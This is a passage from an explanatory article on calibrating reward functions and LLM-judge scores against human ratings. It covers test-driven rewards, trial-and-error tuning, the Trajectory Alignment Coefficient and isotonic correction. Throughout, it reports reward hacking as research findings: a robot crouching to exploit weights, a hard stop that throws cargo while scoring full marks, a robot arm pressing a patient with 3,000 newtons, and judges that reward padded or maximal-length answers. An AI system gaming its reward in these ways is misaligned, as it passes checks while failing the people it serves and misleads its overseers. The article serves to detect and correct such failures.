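where each of the three scores has a maximum of 1. Suppose two of them are perfect. Lowering the height score to 0.8 gives a total of 0.85, while lowering the speed score to 0.8 gives 0.83. A robot can therefore come out ahead by crouching to run faster. The policy trained on this reward did stay upright but failed to keep its torso high enough, even though height has three times the weight of uprightness. The policy trained on tests ran about as fast and met both posture requirements.

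On the tasks Yu and colleagues plotted, the test-driven method matched or beat the hand-written rewards when both used Soft Actor-Critic, a standard algorithm that also encourages varied actions. It learned more slowly at first because it had to learn a reward as well as a policy. With PPO, it did about as well as the hand-written rewards on some tasks and much worse on others. In the running task, the height, angle and speed of the test-driven policy fluctuated more than those of the policy trained on the benchmark's reward. The researchers suggest adding tests for such fluctuations.

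Keeping rewards within a fixed range does not guarantee stable training if the scores keep changing within that range. In another experiment, they trained the reward network directly on the comparisons, with an output layer that kept every reward within fixed limits. Later in training, the network had to keep rescaling its rewards to fit new comparisons within those limits, and the policy became unstable and got worse. Removing the penalty that stopped returns from growing too quickly also made training unstable.

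The results show that designers can do without a carefully weighted reward, although the comparison was favourable. Yu and colleagues built their tests from the same components as the benchmark's rewards, so someone had already worked out what to measure. They also did not have people judge the robots.

Treating two fully successful runs as equal comes close to satisficing, but optimisation still pushes towards certainty because the formal goal is for every run to pass every test. The learned return may also keep rising with speed after the robot has passed the speed test. The tests alone can't replace a satisfaction score. Torso heights of 1.19 and 0.6 both fail a test set at 1.2, so a designer who wants to report how nearly the robot succeeded still needs a calibrated curve for height.

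## Checking a score against people and keeping it calibrated

Even a carefully calibrated curve for torso height can stop matching people's ratings as training changes how the robot moves. Designers rarely check for this. They usually train a policy, watch what it does, and adjust the reward until the behaviour looks right.

### How designers settle on a reward

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) asked researchers how they had designed the rewards in their published work. Researchers replied about eight papers, and in every case they had tuned the reward by trial and error. Only one of the ten papers examined fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending a run.

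*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a controlled study in which experts overfitted the rewards they designed. An overfitted reward works with the algorithm or settings used to tune it, but may fail with others. For example, a designer might raise the score for the half-metre stop from 0.5 to 0.7 because one algorithm then learns faster. People's opinion of the stop hasn't changed, but another algorithm might now learn to stop half a metre away and go no closer.

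The experts also judged each step separately, but training maximises the total over a run. Suppose the stopping robot gets 0.5 for each step spent half a metre from the mark and 1 for reaching the mark, which ends the run, and that both scores match people's ratings. Without discounting, waiting half a metre away for ten steps earns 5, while driving straight to the mark earns little more than 1.

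Tuning one reward for several situations is also difficult because a change that fixes one situation can break another. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) let people design a separate reward for each environment, then inferred a common reward from them. Across a navigation task and a robot-arm task, this took 51.4 per cent less time on average than designing one reward for all environments. It also cut regret, the shortfall from the best possible result, by 69.8 per cent in new environments. In the navigation study, participants were trying to reproduce a behaviour the researchers had shown them, so the results don't show whether the reward matched the participants' own satisfaction.

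Language models now do some of this tuning. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a model writes reward functions, trains policies on them, and revises the most successful rewards. In one round of a system called Eureka, eight rewards for teaching a robot to press a button led to success rates from 0 to 89 per cent. Automation speeds up the search, but the reward it selects may still be badly calibrated.

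### What non-experts can specify

In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) tested whether people without AI expertise could specify behaviour. Participants watched a robot carry a suitcase, stack blocks or drive a passenger. They then either listed the facts that should be true at the end (a goal) or gave points for combinations of facts and actions (a reward). A separate group saw a goal or reward and had to pick the matching video.

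| Task | People | Correct with goals | Correct with rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specify the behaviour | 15 | 18% | 47% |
| The same, with videos marking facts that became false | 5 | 73% | 67% |
| Specify one task, with points for facts only | 15 | 67% | 67% |
| Predict the behaviour | 15 | 93% | 91% |

Many people listed temporary facts as goals, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase", even though the robot had put it down by the end. Clearer videos removed most of the difference between the two methods. Participants still found goals easier than rewards, which took them about 80 per cent longer to write.

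Rani and colleagues counted a reward as correct if the behaviour that earned the most points matched the video. Many different sets of points can pass that test, so it doesn't show whether people can choose points that express degrees of success. The tasks were also small and involved no chance, and the spacing between points matters most when chance is involved.

### A procedure for checking a score

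A designer can check a satisfaction function in five steps.

1. Divide the scale into bands, such as 0 to 0.2 and 0.2 to 0.4, and sample the same number of outcomes from each.
2. Ask people who did not set the curve to rate the outcomes without seeing their scores.
3. Check whether the scores and the ratings put the outcomes in the same order.
4. Check whether the average rating in each band matches the score.
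5. Correct the curve, then test it on outcomes that were not used for the correction.

Sampling only from a well-trained policy would give many outcomes that score near 1 and few that score lower. Policies from different stages of training, or trained on different rewards, produce more varied outcomes.

The designer shouldn't supply the ratings, because someone who has decided that a half-metre stop is worth 0.5 will probably rate it 0.5 again. Raters also need enough information to judge the outcome. In *A Bird's-Eye View*, two of the paper's authors rated how fully simulated robots had completed their tasks. Their ratings correlated with the benchmark scores at 0.78 for tabletop tasks, but only 0.36 for patient care and 0.26 for humanoid control. The paper notes that contact force and speed are hard to judge from video. A low correlation can therefore mean that the raters couldn't see what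 mattered, so the designer should show them the force or speed before changing the curve.

Checking the order of the scores comes first, because an increasing correction can change their spacing but not their order. If people prefer an outcome that scores 0.4 to one that scores 0.7, the score is missing something they care about.

### Checking the order

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, measure agreement on order with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. People compare pairs of runs, and the designer checks which run in each pair has the higher return:

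$$\sigma_{TAC} = \frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

Here $P$ is the number of pairs that have the same order under the reward and the human ratings, and $Q$ is the number that have opposite orders. $X_0$ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and $Y_0$ is the number tied only in the human ratings. The coefficient is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

In the paper's example, a car gets 10 for driving safely, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. A fourth option is to drive safely nine times out of ten and crash the tenth time, which averages 4. This gamble scores higher than staying parked, but most people would rather stay parked. The reward matches people's preferences on the other five of the six pairs of options, so the coefficient is $(5-1)/6 \approx 0.67$.

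Saturation lowers the coefficient by creating ties. Suppose people rank stops at 0.1 m, 2 m and 5 m from best to worst, but the satisfaction function gives them scores of 1, 0 and 0. Two pairs agree, and the third is tied in the reward but not in the human ranking, so the coefficient is $2/\sqrt{3 \times 2} \approx 0.82$.

If the comparisons include gambles, the coefficient can also detect some errors in spacing. Take the stops at 0.1 m, 0.5 m and 2 m, plus the bold policy with a 0.4 chance of a perfect stop. Suppose people prefer the certain stop at 0.5 m to the bold policy. The calibrated score agrees with them on all six pairs, so its coefficient is 1. The squared score reverses only that pair and gets 0.67. Without the gamble, both would get 1. But a preference between gambles can also reflect fear of the worst outcome, so it doesn't test the ratings alone.

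The coefficient doesn't change when the designer multiplies every return by a positive number or adds a constant, so it can't detect scores squeezed into the range from 0.9 to 1. The spacing of the scores needs a separate check.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners. In a small grid world, an agent had to avoid hunger but couldn't eat while thirsty. Participants chose between pairs of reward functions. They picked the one that trained better policies 65 per cent of the time without the coefficient, 93 per cent with it, and 95 per cent when they also saw a chart of the rankings. The "expert" ranking of 12 runs came from the task's own performance measure, so the study shows that the coefficient helps people use a good ranking, but not that human rankings would be as good.

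Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, used real judgements from one of the authors, who compared 148 pairs of video clips. Eleven practitioners then tuned eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander. Rewards from the six who saw the coefficient led to landings on the pad 63 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the other five. The 20 per cent average has a standard error of 20 percentage points, which is possible with five people only if one person's reward almost always worked and the other four almost never did. If one more person in that group had produced a reward that worked, the difference would have roughly halved.

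The coefficient didn't save participants much work either. Those who saw it adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for those who didn't. The researchers therefore also trained reward models to maximise a smooth version of the coefficient. Like Kharyal and colleagues' ranking loss, its ideal version depends only on order, so a designer who wants a satisfaction score must still calibrate the result.

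### Checking and correcting the spacing

Suppose people rate outcomes from five bands, and the average ratings are as follows.

| Score | Average rating | Gap | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.325 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.325 |
| 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.85 |

People rank one of the ten pairs of bands in the opposite order to the score, so the alignment coefficient for the band averages is $(9-1)/10 = 0.8$. The gap between score and rating averages 0.09 across the five bands, but it is 0.20 in the middle band. If 60 per cent of the policy's outcomes score 0.5 and 10 per cent fall in each of the other bands, the average gap weighted by outcomes is 0.145.

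The error in the middle of the scale can change what the system learns. On the original scale, a guaranteed 0.5 is worth the same as an even chance of 0.1 or 0.9. On the scale of human ratings, the guaranteed outcome is worth 0.30 and the gamble is worth 0.45.

The last column uses isotonic regression, which fits values that never decrease as the score rises and keeps their total squared distance from the ratings as small as possible. The procedure goes up the list and averages neighbouring ratings wherever one is lower than the one before. Here 0.35 is followed by 0.30, so both become 0.325. If that average had been lower than the rating before it, the procedure would have averaged all three. The overall average stays at 0.47.

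To correct a score between two bands, the designer can draw a straight line between the bands' corrected scores. An original score of 0.6 then becomes about 0.56. The ratings don't determine the correction below 0.1 or above 0.9, so the designer also needs to collect ratings in those ranges.

The corrected curve is flat between 0.3 and 0.5, which may be a mistake, because a system in that range gains nothing by improving. If 25 people rated each band with a standard deviation of 0.2, each average has a standard error of 0.04, so a difference of 0.05 between two bands could easily be chance. About 250 independent ratings per band would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of that size. But a score of 0.5 is 0.20 above the human average, which is five standard errors. The designer should lower the score there but could keep a slight upward slope until more ratings arrive.

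### Correcting a judge's scores

The same procedure works when a language-model judge supplies the scores, but a judge's errors may depend on more than the score. In *LLM-Rubric*, Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2025) ask a judge several questions about a text and record the probability it gives each answer. They then train a small neural network to predict each human rater's answers from these probabilities, using some parameters shared by all raters and some specific to each person. With nine questions about conversations with an AI assistant, the network predicted overall satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 4 with a typical error below 0.5, about half that of the uncalibrated baseline.

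That error is up to 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score can still separate a poor answer from a good one, but it can't reliably distinguish an answer that deserves 0.6 from one that deserves 0.5.

Later work often uses isotonic regression. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) fits a separate correction for each judge on each dataset, because some judges are consistently stricter or more lenient than people. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used 300 expert-panel scores of model diagnoses and 30 of ward diagnoses to correct three overly strict judges. The average difference from the experts fell to zero, but the method guarantees this on the data used to fit it. The correction also narrowed the range of scores, because it raised them while the maximum stayed at 5. A narrower range is appropriate if experts see little difference between those diagnoses, but the smaller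 score differences make them harder to distinguish in training.

A curve based only on the judge's score treats long and short answers with the same score alike, even if the judge favours length. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) therefore combines the score with the answer's length before applying isotonic regression, which improved the accuracy of its rankings. Accounting for length matters even more in training, where a policy can learn to write longer answers.

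Applying an increasing correction to a single score keeps the answers in the same order, so it can't fix a judge that ranks them badly. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found that putting human-rated examples in the judge's prompt helped more than rescaling its scores to fit human ratings. Even with the examples, the judge's scores had a correlation of only 0.184 with human ratings on new items, so it remained a poor substitute for human raters.

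Agreement between judges doesn't solve this either. *CalibratedRubric* (2026) selects criteria partly by how often judges agree on them, and needs no human labels. This can identify criteria that judges apply consistently, but two equally lenient judges will agree with each other and still fail to match human ratings.

Calibrating scores across prompts requires a shared standard. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) uses rubric criteria to place a judge's comparisons on a common scale, then checks the result against blind human grades. It finds that rescaling each query's scores without the rubric doesn't make a given score mean the same thing across queries, which is consistent with Whitfill and Slocum's example of the dangerous medical error.

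### Grades corrected by later success

*SCRIBE* (Jiang and Ferraro, 2026) calibrates a judge's grades against final results instead of human ratings. It trains language models to solve problems with tools such as a Python interpreter. The judge grades each intermediate step, or subgoal, from 0 to 3. For each type of subgoal, the researchers calculate how often each grade leads to a correct final result. If a 2 leads to success about as often as a 3, they raise the reward for a 2. If a grade overestimates correctness, they lower its reward.

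On a mathematics competition test, SCRIBE raised the accuracy of a four-billion-parameter model from 43.3 to 63.3 per cent, while a simpler method that rewarded individual steps reached 51.7 per cent. The methods differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much the recalibration contributed.

A reward calibrated to success rates measures the chance of success from that step on under the current policy. That has a clear meaning, but it is more like a Q-value than a human rating of the step. Suppose that early in training, 40 per cent of steps graded 2 and 70 per cent of steps graded 3 lead to success. The model then learns to check its work, and the rates become 68 and 72 per cent. Recalibration would now give a 2 almost the same reward as a 3, although the steps graded 2 are as flawed as before.

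That may be what a designer wants for a mathematics problem with a checkable answer. It works less well when people care how a system reaches its result, and it can't work for an objective such as "answer helpfully" unless someone first decides what counts as success.

Jiang and Ferraro also checked 100 subgoals by hand and found no systematic disagreement with the judge's grades. But they asked only whether each grade was reasonable, which is an easier test than comparing it with an independent rating.

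### Outcomes that nobody rated

A designer checks a reward in familiar situations, but the trained system will encounter others. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) therefore treats a reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations they had in mind. The system plans cautiously in situations where the reward doesn't provide that evidence.

Training makes this problem worse because it searches for new ways to score highly. The stopping robot might learn to brake so hard that it stops at the mark but throws its cargo onto the floor. The satisfaction function gives this stop a 1 because people rated only distances. More ratings of gentle stops would not reveal the error, and capping the score would not prevent this kind of reward hacking.

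In *A Bird's-Eye View*, nine of 67 trained policies for simulated humanoids earned more than 75 per cent of the benchmark's reward for walking or crawling, but the raters judged all nine unnatural. In another simulated task, a robot scored well on the benchmark for scratching a patient's arm, but at one point it pressed with more than 3,000 newtons. Only two people rated the behaviour, and both were authors, but few people would dispute that this much force would cause severe pain.

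Calibration can also fail when the mix of outcomes changes, even if every kind of outcome is familiar. Suppose a judge gives 0.8 to both concise and padded answers, while people rate the concise ones 0.82 and the padded ones 0.50. If 90 per cent of the answers in the calibration sample are concise, the average human rating across the sample is 0.79 and the judge looks accurate. If training raises the share of padded answers to 70 per cent, the average human rating falls to 0.60. A score of 0.8 is then 0.2 too high on average, although neither the judge nor the raters have changed.

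Designers should therefore keep sampling outcomes from the current policy, especially those with high scores, and ask people to rate them.

### Raters and judges that change

Raters may become stricter as a system improves, which is what range–frequency theory predicts. To detect this, the designer can mix recordings of old outcomes into each new round. If the same recording of the half-metre stop received 0.50 in the first round and 0.35 in the second, the raters have become stricter.

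To keep the original scale, the designer can use the old recordings to convert new ratings, so a new stop rated 0.35 in the second round would get 0.50. If people's satisfaction itself has changed, the designer should adopt the new ratings instead and record which version of the scale each result uses.

Jiang and Ferraro tested their judge by choosing 20 subgoals for each type of task and having it grade each one five times at different points in training. Only two of the tool-use subgoals received slightly different grades. This suggests that the judge was consistent on those subgoals, but Cole's results show that a graded judge's cutpoints can drift on the new answers that training produces.

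Replacing the judge is a bigger change. Liu and colleagues trained a model whose average score on a science test ranged from 0.345 to 0.406, depending on which of five judges supplied the reward. Answer length also varied with the judge. In a test on 1,000 health conversations, 97 per cent of answers reached a 4,000-character limit after training with one judge, compared with 16 per cent after training with another and 4 per cent before training. A correction fitted to one of these judges may not work for another.

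Designers sometimes have to replace a model. *A Bird's-Eye View* notes that some earlier reward-design systems are hard to reproduce because the models they relied on are no longer available. A designer who has stored a set of outputs with human ratings can fit a new correction without collecting every rating again, as long as those outputs still resemble what the policy produces.

### How often to ask people again

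Most of these projects collected human judgements once. Jiang and Ferraro report a single check of 100 subgoals, although they regrouped their subgoals and updated the grading instructions every 1,000 training steps. The author who served as the lunar-lander expert compared the 148 pairs before participants began tuning. REvolve, one of the systems covered in *A Bird's-Eye View*, uses human preferences to select rewards as it revises them. This can keep the order of outcomes up to date, but preferences between guaranteed outcomes don't update the spacing between their scores.

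The cost of another round depends mainly on how long each rating takes. Checking 100 outcomes with 25 ratings each requires 2,500 ratings. White and colleagues' participants gave 14 ratings a minute on short robot clips, and at that rate the check would take about three hours of rating time. Rani and colleagues paid participants 18.50 dollars an hour, so the ratings would cost about 55 dollars, before recruitment and platform fees. If raters had to read a long answer for two minutes before each rating, the same check would take 83 hours and cost about 1,540 dollars. Hiring doctors or other specialists would cost much more.

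To collect fewer ratings, the designer can start with a full check and then run smaller ones during training. For example, each later round could include ten old outcomes and 40 new ones, which halves the number of ratings. The designer should run another full check after replacing the judge, or when ratings of the new outcomes no longer match their scores.
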